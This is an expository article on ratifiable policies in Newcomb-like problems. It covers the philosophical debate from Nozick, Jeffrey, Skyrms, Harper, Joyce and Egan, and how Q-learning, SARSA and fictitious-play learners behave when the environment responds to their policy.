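# Ratifiable policies in Newcomb-like problems, and why value-based learners cannot converge to any others

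## Newcomb's problem and how a value-based learner works

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is ratifiable if every action it takes is still best once the world has responded to that policy. The idea comes from philosophers' work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a chooser and a predictor. It entered machine learning in 2021, when Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that value-based learners, a widely used family of programs that learn from reward, can settle only on ratifiable policies, even when another policy would earn more.

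### A predictor and two boxes

According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the puzzle, and it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the chooser would take both. The chooser knows all of this. In Nozick's restatement for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the chooser will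 let a random event decide.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box rests on the predictor's record. Nearly everyone who took one box in the past left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the expected payoffs for a chooser who is 95% confident that the prediction is right. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. The break-even accuracy is only 0.5005, a figure that many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column found for themselves.

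The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the opaque box. In each column of the table, taking both pays exactly $1,000 more, so taking both dominates. The textbook adds a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. Whatever the friend sees, the friend will advise taking both, so the chooser can follow that advice without hearing it. Past one-boxers are richer, but people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, the one-boxers owed their million to the situation the predictor put them in, and their choice cost them $1,000.

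Behind the two answers stand two rules for computing expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world *given* the act:

EU_e(A) = Σ U(A and S_i) · P(S_i | A)

Richard Jeffrey built his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* on this quantity, as he recalls in a later chapter, *Decision*. Because the act is evidence about the forecast, the rule favours one box. Causal decision theory instead takes states that the act cannot influence, and weights them by their plain probabilities:

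EU_c(A) = Σ U(A and S_i) · P(S_i)

If the chooser assigns probability *m* to the million being there, taking one box has an expected payoff of 1,000,000*m* and taking both has an expected payoff of 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 for every *m*.

Nozick argued against relying on evidence alone by imagining a man whose father may have carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers to scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career can't change who his father was. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), also concluded that the non-causal theory is simpler but sometimes gives wrong answers. Defenders of taking one box reply that one-boxers end up with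 the money. The dispute is still open. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's column with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes one attempt to reconcile one-boxing with causal decision theory. A causal theorist can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box ahead of time, because the disposition earns the million, while still holding that the act of taking one box is irrational when the moment comes, because it forgoes a thousand. In a learning program, the disposition corresponds to the policy, and the act corresponds to the single action the program draws from it.

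### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its standard model of the world is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to a next state *s′*. One function gives the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action, and another gives the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For example, suppose a workshop owner has one machine, which is either sound or worn, and each day either runs it or repairs it. Running a sound machine earns money but may wear it out, while a repair costs money today and makes the machine sound tomorrow.

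A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It may be deterministic ("always repair a worn machine") or it may randomise. The agent's aim is a large total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps the total finite as long as the rewards are bounded. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, which is a common choice for problems with a single state, called bandit problems.

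The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward. Many algorithms use action values to find it. The action value q_π(a | s) is the expected discounted reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. An MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises. In each state, this policy takes an action whose value is highest, given optimal behaviour from then on. An agent that knew these optimal values could act optimally without any more learning or planning.

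### Estimating the values

A value-based learner starts without them. It also lacks the two functions that describe the environment, and the kind at issue here never tries to reconstruct them. It keeps a table of estimates, the Q-values, with one entry Q_t(a | s) for each state and action at time *t*, and corrects an entry whenever it has tried the action concerned. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in the 1980s, the correction is

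Q_{t+1}(a | s) = (1 − α) · Q_t(a | s) + α · [ r + γ · max Q_t(a′ | s′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is a fresh estimate of what the action was worth: the reward that came in, plus the discounted value of the best-looking action from the state that followed.

In the workshop example, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The machine is worn, and the table's entry for repairing it is 4. The owner repairs it at a cost of 2, so *r* = −2, and the machine is now sound. The highest entry for a sound machine is 10, so the bracket comes to −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The new entry for repairing a worn machine is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3, a tenth of the way from 4 to 7. The high value of a sound machine has raised the entry for repairing a worn one. Over many such steps, value spreads backwards from rewarding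 states to the actions that lead to them.

SARSA, named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, is closely related to Q-learning. It differs only in the bracket, where it uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest value among the available actions.

In a bandit problem with γ = 0, the second half of the bracket is zero, so the two methods are the same. If the learning rate is also 1/*n* on the *n*th trial of an action, the Q-value is the average of all rewards received from that action so far.

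### Choosing while still learning

A learner that always took the action with the highest value in its table could get stuck on a worse action. Suppose one action pays 4 every time, and another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 5. If the second action happens to pay 0 on its first trial, a purely greedy learner never tries it again, and its entry stays at 0. So the learner must sometimes take actions that look inferior, which is called exploration.

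The ε-greedy rule takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the action with the higher Q-value gets probability 0.9 and the other gets 0.1, whether their Q-values differ by 0.01 or by 1,000.

Softmax is sensitive to the gap. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is a positive number called the temperature:

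π(a | s) = exp(Q(a | s)/β) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | s)/β)

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4. At temperature 1, softmax chooses the better one with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. At temperature 0.2, the gap counts five times as much, and the probability rises to about 0.993. The probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature, so if both fall to 0.01, it is 0.73 again. A softmax learner can therefore keep mixing two actions at very low temperatures if the gap between their estimated values shrinks fast enough. An ε-greedy learner with a small ε cannot, because it always gives one action nearly all the probability.

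A learner that stops exploring may never correct an unlucky estimate, but exploring at a constant rate wastes a fixed share of its steps on actions that it has good reason to think worse. Theorists therefore want the learner both to take every action in every state infinitely often and to be greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of its taking a highest-valued action tends to 1.

The two demands are compatible if exploration decreases slowly enough. In a bandit problem with ε = 1/*t* at step *t*, the exploration probabilities tend to 0, but their sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability 1 the learner explores infinitely many times. With ε = 1/*t*², the sum is finite and exploration almost surely ends. The same threshold applies to softmax, but how slowly the temperature must fall depends on the rewards. At a temperature of 1/ln *t*, an action whose Q-value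 is 1 below the best keeps a probability of about 1/*t*, so the learner continues to try it. If the gap is 2, the probability is about 1/*t*² and the learner almost surely stops trying that action.

### The classical guarantee

Watkins and Peter Dayan published a convergence theorem for Q-learning in finite MDPs in 1992. The Q-values converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as rates of 1/*n* do. The infinite sum allows an entry to move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise die away. The table converges even if exploration never fades, because Q-learning's bracket contains the value of the best next action, whatever the learner does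 next. Exploration must fade for the learner's *behaviour* to become optimal too. With SARSA, exploration must fade for the table to become optimal as well, since the bracket includes the exploratory actions.

The core of the proof starts from the Bellman equation, in which each optimal value equals the expected reward plus γ times the highest optimal value in the next state. The bracket in Q-learning's update is a noisy sample of the right-hand side, with current estimates in place of the true values. Suppose the worst entry in the table is off by 10. The highest estimate in any next state is then off by at most 10, so with γ = 0.9 the bracket is off by at most 9 on average. Repeated updates bring the worst error down towards 9, then 8.1, and so on towards zero.

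All of this assumes that the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions. The policy then affects how often each entry gets new data, but not the distribution the data come from. An entry's rewards from the first day and the thousandth are therefore samples from the same distribution, so averaging them makes sense.

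Newcomb's problem can satisfy this assumption. In most versions, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the chooser cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP can represent such a case. A Q-learner that played repeatedly against a 95% accurate predictor would average about $950,000 when it took one box and $51,000 when it took both, so it would learn to take one.

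The situation is different if the predictor forecasts the policy. Suppose a learner takes one box with probability 0.9, and a predictor who knows this fills the opaque box with probability 0.9, whichever action the learner then takes. Taking one box now yields $900,000 on average, and taking both yields $901,000. If the learner takes one box with probability 0.1, the averages are $100,000 and $101,000. The same action in the same state has a different value under each policy, so whenever learning shifts the policy, it also shifts the values the learner is trying to estimate. Bell and colleagues think this version is more realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code knows the odds. The classical theorem does not cover this version, which leaves open whether a value-based learner still settles on a policy and, if it does, whether that policy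 earns the most.

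## Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable choice, and the dispute over it

The evidential theory that Jeffrey published in 1965 favours taking one box. Newcomb's problem and cases like it convinced him that this was a mistake, and in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, in 1983, he added a requirement meant to correct it. He did not adopt causal decision theory because he wanted a theory that used only probabilities and desirabilities, with no separate notion of cause. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) lists the ways philosophers had responded to Newcomb-like cases, from "stonewalling" (taking one box and defending it), through conservative revisions of the evidential theory, such as Jeffrey's, to replacing it with a causal one.

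Jeffrey requires a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best when the agent supposes he has decided on it and takes into account whatever that decision reveals about the world. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives Jeffrey's wording, that the act must have "maximum estimated desirability" by the probabilities the agent thinks he would have "if he finally decided to perform that act". Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes a shorter version, that one should choose for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen".

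### Deciding and doing

The test requires that a person can decide on one act and perform another. For example, someone can decide to take only the opaque box and then, by a slip or a last-second lapse, take both. Without that possibility, "taking both boxes, given that I take only one" is a contradiction, and the chooser has no alternatives to compare with the act he has decided on.

Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions and gets 95% of them right, whichever way they go. Suppose also that once the chooser has decided, what his hands then do gives no further evidence about the opaque box. The expected payoffs are:

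| | Takes the opaque box only | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on the opaque box only | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | $50,000 | $51,000 |

Jeffrey's original theory compares the top left entry with the bottom right one, $950,000 against $51,000, and so favours one box. The ratifiability test compares entries within a row. A chooser who has decided on one box expects the million to be there, and so would do better to take both. A chooser who has decided on both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, and taking both is still worth $1,000 more. Only the decision to take both boxes is therefore ratifiable. This holds at any level of accuracy, because the right-hand entry in each row is always $1,000 higher than the left-hand one. However, most people who make the ratifiable decision get only $1,000.

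Much depends on the assumption that the act provides no evidence beyond what the decision already provides. Bas van Fraassen challenged it with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. His prisoner plays against a clone, who resembles him in his slips as well as his decisions. If the prisoner decides to stay loyal but betrays by mistake, the clone has probably done the same. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem might foresee slips. If people who decide on one box but take both find the opaque box full only 5% of the time, the top row of the table becomes $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, and the decision to take one box passes the test.

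Skyrms notes that Jeffrey himself reported the clone case in the 1983 edition. Jeffrey later came to see ratifiability as a flawed remedy, and he eventually argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions. He thought that people who face them have so much evidence of a correlation between their acts and the state of the world that they cannot regard their choices as causes of what happens, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely.

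### What the formal versions assume

Jeffrey's definition was informal. Skyrms made it exact by borrowing from Leonard Savage, whose older theory separates acts from the states of the world that acts cannot influence. Write U(B | A) for the expected utility of doing B when each state has the probability it would have on the supposition that one does A:

U(B | A) = Σ U(B and S_i) · P(S_i | A)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. Supposing that one chooses A fixes the probabilities used to evaluate every act, so the clone causes no trouble. But applying the test requires deciding which propositions count as states outside the chooser's influence, and that is a causal judgement. Skyrms points out that anyone who has made this judgement can find the right act most simply by calculating causal expected utilities, and does not need ratifiability for Jeffrey's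 purpose.

James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) defines ratifiability in openly causal terms, and Joyce has argued elsewhere that ratificationist arguments, where they are valid, tacitly presuppose causal decision theory. He also rejects Jeffrey's last position, that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. In Joyce's view, a deliberating agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the immediate causes of her acts that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. Newcomb problems would then be real decisions, and counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

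Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalized ratifiability differently, using beliefs about what would happen if one acted otherwise. Shin found that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide under certain restrictions on those beliefs. Some restrictions seem unavoidable, because Skyrms proved that agreement cannot hold in general. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts the chooser will perform and arranges a reward for that act, worth 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. She is certain that the demon predicts correctly, so the evidential values of the acts are 1 and 2 throughout her deliberation. If she settles on Act 1, however, she is sure that the demon has set up the reward for Act 1, so the causal values are 1 and 0. If she settles on Act 2, they are 0 and 2. The two theories never assign the same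 pair of values. Skyrms allows that one might avoid this result by declaring her starting beliefs inadmissible.

The demon case also shows, as Newcomb's problem does not, that two acts can both be ratifiable even though one pays twice as much as the other. If the chooser begins 90% sure that the demon foresaw Act 1, the causal expected utilities are 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2. She therefore leans towards Act 1, and the more she leans that way, the better it looks. She ends up with 1 when she could have had 2, and she never has a reason to regret her choice.

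### Death in Damascus

In other cases no act is ratifiable. The best known is Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), which adapts an old tale that Somerset Maugham used in a play. Death meets a man in Damascus, looks surprised, and tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier, and that the man knows this. He will die if and only if the book lists the city he is in.

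Once he decides on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that the book says Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason. On the causal theory, each choice therefore undermines itself. On the evidential theory there is no puzzle, since the two cities are equally bad.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats the story as a game against Death, with a utility of −100 for dying and 0 for a reprieve. He lets the man choose by a chance device and assumes that Death can foresee the odds but not how the device will fall. If the man gives each city a probability of one half, Death is equally likely to be in either, and each city has an expected utility of −50. No alternative does better, so the even mixture is ratifiable, and it is far better than near-certain death. The pure choices remain unratifiable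 even if the man slightly prefers one city. If his mother lives in Damascus and seeing her adds 5 to every outcome there, evidential theory favours staying over going to Aleppo, but a decision to stay still makes Aleppo look better by nearly 95.

Harper concludes from cases like this one that only ratifiable acts are admissible. Committing to an unratifiable act gives a person evidence that the commitment is irrational, so they cannot carry it out with full awareness of what they are doing. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility, given one's present beliefs. He admits that this is radical, because the act with the highest causal expected utility overall may not be ratifiable.

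Harper defends the rule by pointing out that game theory has long required the same thing. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Suppose a player has two options and expects her opponent to make his best reply to whichever she picks, although he chooses independently of her. She gets 3 from the first option if he makes his best reply to it, and 2 from the second if he makes his best reply to that. The evidential theory favours the first. But if he has made his best reply to the first, she would get 10 by switching to the second, so the first is unstable. In the equilibrium, she takes the second option and gets 2. Game theorists accept this result, and also that many games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. Harper thinks philosophers should take the same attitude to a man who can do no better than toss a coin between Damascus and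 Aleppo.

Skyrms showed that ratifiability is closely related to equilibrium in games. If someone knows that she will maximise expected utility after receiving some information, and knows how she will break any ties, she can be sure in advance that her choice will be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, she is therefore certain from the outset that she will take both boxes. If all the players in a game know this about themselves and share the same initial probabilities, they are in what Robert Aumann named a correlated equilibrium, in which each acts on private information and none could gain by acting on it differently. If they also know what everyone is going to do, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Aumann's 1987 argument relied on ratifiability without using the word.

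None of this obliges a lone chooser to accept the ratifiability requirement. An equilibrium is a plausible forecast of what players will do when each knows that the others are rational. A man facing an appointment book is choosing alone, and it is harder to see why he should refuse the best available act merely because he will wish he had done something else.

### When the ratifiable option looks foolish

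The shell game, which Skyrms devised and Harper retells, shows the difficulty. A very good predictor has put money under three shells, based on which one he predicted the player would choose. If he predicted shell 1, he put 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If he predicted shell 2, he put $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If he predicted shell 3, he put $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. A player who decides on shell 2 wishes she had decided on shell 3, and vice versa. The only pure choice she would not regret is shell 1, which yields just 10 cents.

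Harper answers that taking shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third is also ratifiable, if the predictor foresees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. This mixture has an expected payoff of about $73. He makes the same reply to a case from Reed Richter, in which two partners each get 10 if both choose the first of two options, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose the second. Each expects the other to do as he does. Choosing the first option looks sensible but is unratifiable, because if the partner also chooses it, switching to the second would pay 100. Harper's ratifiable mixture gives the first option a probability of 0.9244 and has an expected payoff of 16.8, more than the 10 each gets if both choose the first. The mixture has this payoff only because the partner uses the same probabilities but draws separately. If their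 draws always matched, its expected payoff would be about −66.

Someone may also have no chance device available. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz suggests that she doesn't need one. He argues that, strictly speaking, a deliberator selects a state of mind and not an overt act, and that being undecided is one such state. In his example, a near-perfect predictor fills a black box and a white box. If he expects her to open the black box, he puts $2 in it and $1 million in the white one. If he expects her to open the white box, he puts $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. She can also open neither and receive one cent, and if he expects that, he leaves both boxes empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, but it is a silly one. If indecision counts as an option, being torn between the two boxes is also ratifiable and has a much higher expected payoff. Schwarz is "not entirely convinced"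 by his proposal, and asks what would happen if somebody punished indecision.

Andy Egan uses unstable choices to argue against causal decision theory in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; journal publication 2007). He describes Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. He initially thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath, so by causal expected utility he should press. Egan reports that almost everyone finds pressing irrational.

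Adding a ratifiability requirement is of limited help, because it rules out both pressing and refraining. A man who has decided to press has good reason to think he is about to kill himself, and a man who has decided to refrain has good reason to think he would survive pressing. The published version adds a case from Anil Gupta in which people who lean towards cigars would be better off with cigarettes, people who lean towards cigarettes would be better off with cigars, and both groups would do worst by abstaining. Only the decision to abstain is ratifiable, since abstaining tends to suit the people who choose it. Egan took this to refute every form of ratificationism. But Gupta's case has the same structure as the shell game, so anyone who accepts Harper's mixtures there has at least the beginning of a reply.

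Defenders of causal decision theory have mostly questioned whether Egan's examples work. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. According to *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, Egan judges the theory by a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one the theory evaluates. The same paper concedes that the theory can recommend acts that look worse as soon as one has decided on them, which is a problem for any account of how people form and keep intentions. Schwarz thinks a rational Paul could decide neither to press the button nor to refrain, and it is natural to think he should end up undecided.

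Joyce gives the fullest reply, using numbers for another of Egan's examples, the Murder Lesion. The chooser has a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. A brain lesion that 30% of people have makes their hands tremble, so that they miss. It also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. The chooser first values shooting at 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, so shooting looks better than refraining. But three quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if she supposes that she shoots, the value of shooting falls to −5 and refraining looks better. Only an eighth of those who refrain have it, so if she supposes that she refrains, shooting would have been worth 7.5, which is better than refraining, and so neither act is ratifiable.

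Joyce denies that causal decision theory tells her to shoot. He says expected utilities should guide action only when they rest on all available evidence about what the acts would cause, and her own leaning is part of that evidence. If she leans towards shooting, she should raise her estimate that she has the lesion, which makes shooting less attractive. If she leans away from it, the reverse happens. Her beliefs stop changing when the probability of the lesion is one half and both acts have an expected utility of 0, and she may then do either. Joyce thus replaces ratifiability as a test for acts with a requirement that the chooser's beliefs be in equilibrium. This explains why neither act seems clearly right, but readers who share Egan's conviction that she must not shoot will find it hard to accept that shooting is permissible.

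### When a ratifiable act exists, and what randomizing costs

The defence relies heavily on mixtures, so it matters when a ratifiable mixture exists. Skyrms suggested conditions in 1990 without proving a theorem, and Halpern later proved one. With finitely many states and pure acts, at least one act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable if two conditions hold. First, randomizing has no effect of its own on outcomes, meaning that in any state the outcome of a mixture is the corresponding mixture of the pure acts' outcomes. Second, randomizing is not itself evidence about the state, meaning that the probability of each state given a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities given the pure acts.

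The proof is similar to Nash's proof that games have equilibria. Each mixture *x* has a set of mixtures that would look best on the supposition that one has chosen *x*. A mixture is ratifiable if it belongs to its own set. Expected utilities change continuously as *x* changes, and each set is non-empty and contains every mixture of its members. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some *x* belongs to its own set.

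Halpern uses a red box and a blue box to show why the second condition matters. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box he expects the chooser to leave. Neither box is ratifiable, but choosing each with probability one half is. No choice is ratifiable, however, if the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees that the chooser will randomize. Anyone who has decided to randomize would then do better to take the red box, and anyone who has decided on the red box would do better to take the blue one.

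The Murder Lesion can violate the same condition. As Joyce observes, if the chooser tosses a coin and her decision to toss it is unrelated to the lesion, the probability of the lesion stays at 0.3, and shooting outright is still worth 4, more than any mixture. Under Halpern's condition, a mixture that gives shooting a probability of 0.6 would put the probability of the lesion at exactly 0.5 and would be ratifiable. Whether a mixture helps therefore depends on what deciding to randomize reveals about the chooser, which the story has to specify.

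The condition that randomizing carries no penalty may also fail. Harper regards cases with no ratifiable act as "genuinely pathological" and doesn't mind if causal decision theory gives no advice in them. Halpern replies that a penalty for randomizing isn't pathological, because randomizing takes mental effort. His example is rock, paper, scissors, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. If randomizing carries even a small penalty, the game has no equilibrium. A player who randomizes could do at least as well by always making the best reply to the opponent's strategy, and would avoid the penalty. But if neither player randomizes, at least one of them always has a reason to switch.

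Halpern does not think people should always choose ratifiable acts. He thinks they should take the act that is best by causal decision theory, and if they regret it afterwards, "so be it". Skyrms similarly says that a chooser who can see that her problem has no ratifiable solution may as well forget about ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility. The ratifiability requirement is most persuasive when the chooser can randomize among acts without penalty and without arousing suspicion. When she can't, the requirement is impossible to meet.

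### Deliberating until the two theories agree

Jeffrey hoped that, by the end of careful deliberation, evidential theory would favour taking both boxes without any help from causal notions. Ellery Eells tried to show how it could. Suppose the chooser feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she knows whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and both theories favour taking both. Real choosers have no such tickle, but Eells thought that knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, could have the same effect. He argued that whatever the predictor relied on must influence a rational person's choice through what she believes and wants, so if she knows these completely, she has already taken that evidence into account.

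The correlation must fade almost completely before the evidential theory stops favouring one box, because the second box adds only $1,000 to a possible million. The theory favours one box as long as the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given that she takes one box than given that she takes both.

In a model that Skyrms built in the 1980s, deliberation need not get that far. At each moment the chooser leans further towards whichever act has the higher evidential value. The gap between the probabilities of the million given each act shrinks to nothing as she nears certainty about either act. If she starts out undecided, the gap is wide and she leans towards taking one box. As she grows surer of that, the gap narrows to 0.001, where the two acts tie. If she leaned any further, taking both boxes would have the higher value and she would lean back, so she stays almost sure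 that she will take one box. She ends up certain of taking both only if she starts out fairly confident that she will.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that she has no reason to stop at that point. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so further reflection could tell her more. In his model, the two probabilities keep moving towards each other as long as they differ, however sure she is of what she will do. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but the gap between the probabilities keeps shrinking until it falls below 0.001. She then starts to lean towards taking both, and ends up certain that she will. Huttegger specifies only the direction of each change, not its speed, so the result does not depend on finely tuned equations.

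Huttegger claims only a partial reconciliation. The gap may stay open if the chooser believes that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she could not discover by reflecting. She then thinks that something besides her beliefs, her desires and her decision rule influences her choice, and Huttegger says that she does not see herself as acting with integrity. Lewis had objected to Eells that a theory of decision should guide such people too. Huttegger answers that one should compare two theories in their best versions, as they apply to agents who can carry them out. Given the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, however, even a small remaining gap matters. If it is a tenth of a percentage point, taking both boxes is no better than taking one by the evidential theory, and if it is any larger, she will take one.

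## Learning before 2021: games, hidden states and early Newcomb learners

Long before 2021, researchers had studied learners whose environment responds to them. Game theorists began with two players who learn from each other. A similar difficulty arises in reinforcement learning when the learner sees only part of the world's state. A few researchers had also given learners Newcomb's problem itself, and most of those learners took one box.

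### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute solutions to games. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each counts how often the opponent has used each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the opponent's next action, and plays a best reply.

Bell and colleagues point out that this resembles value-based learning. An action's expected payoff against the opponent's past frequencies is the average payoff it would have earned if the player had used it in every round so far. A fictitious player therefore has something like a Q-value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. Unlike a Q-learner, he knows the payoffs, so he can update every action's value after each round and does not need to explore.

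If the frequencies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose that a player's frequency of action *i* converges to a tenth, although another action *j* has an expected payoff 1 higher against the opponent's limiting frequencies. Expected payoffs change continuously with the opponent's frequencies, so from some round onwards *j*'s expected payoff is at least 0.5 higher against the opponent's frequencies so far. The player then never uses *i* again, and its frequency falls towards zero, which contradicts the assumption. So every action whose frequency converges to a positive value is a best reply to the opponent's limiting frequencies.

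Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies do settle in every two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Death in Damascus becomes such a game if Death goes to the city the man has visited more often, while the man goes to the city Death has visited less often. If both start in Damascus and choose it whenever there is a tie, the man stays 1 round before switching cities, then 5, 9, 13 and so on, adding four rounds each time. Each stay still becomes a smaller share of all the rounds played so far. The hundredth lasts 397 rounds but makes up only 2% of the total, so the man's frequencies approach one half for each city, the mixture Harper recommended.

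Koichi Miyasawa proved in 1961 that the frequencies also settle in two-player games with two actions each, if the payoffs contain no exact ties. But players can do badly even when their frequencies settle. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both start with A, so both switch to B. The record is now even, and if both break the tie in favour of A, they return to A together and then to B again. Each player's frequencies approach one half. If the players randomised independently at those frequencies, they would be in equilibrium with an expected payoff of 0.5 each, but these two always get 0 because their moves always coincide.

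### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that when each player has three actions, even the action frequencies may never settle. In the usual version of his game, Row gets 1 for choosing the same action as Column. Column gets 1 for playing B against A, C against B, or A against C. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, and both average a payoff of 1/3.

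Suppose both start with A, and a player changes action only when another has become strictly better. Column sees that Row has played A, so he moves to B. Row keeps playing A until Column's Bs outnumber his As, and then she moves to B as well. Column waits until her Bs outnumber her As before he moves to C, and so on:

| Row plays | Column plays | Who gets 1 | Rounds this lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
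| A | A | Row | 1 |
| A | B | Column | 2 |
| B | B | Row | 4 |
| B | C | Column | 7 |
| C | C | Row | 12 |
| C | A | Column | 19 |
| A | A | Row | 29 |

The stretches lengthen because each player has to outweigh an ever longer record before the other reacts. In the long run each stretch is about 1.47 times as long as the last (the ratio solves *x*³ = *x*² + 1), so each stretch makes up about 32% of the whole record when it ends. That is enough to keep each action's share swinging between roughly 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

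Although the players do not reach an equilibrium, one of them gets 1 in every round, so their combined payoff is higher than the 2/3 it would average in equilibrium. Failing to reach an equilibrium and earning little are therefore different problems, although a learner can have both.

### Learners that see only part of the state

A lone learner in an ordinary MDP can face a similar circularity if it cannot see the whole state. Suppose the workshop owner can't tell whether her machine is sound or worn. Running a sound machine earns 10 and wears it out, running a worn one earns 2, and a repair makes the machine sound for the next day. Each day she repairs with probability *x*. The machine is sound only if she repaired it the day before, so running it earns 2 + 8*x* on average. That is 2.8 if she repairs one day in ten and 9.2 if she repairs nine days in ten. This average changes with her policy,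 but only because her policy determines how often the machine is sound when she runs it.

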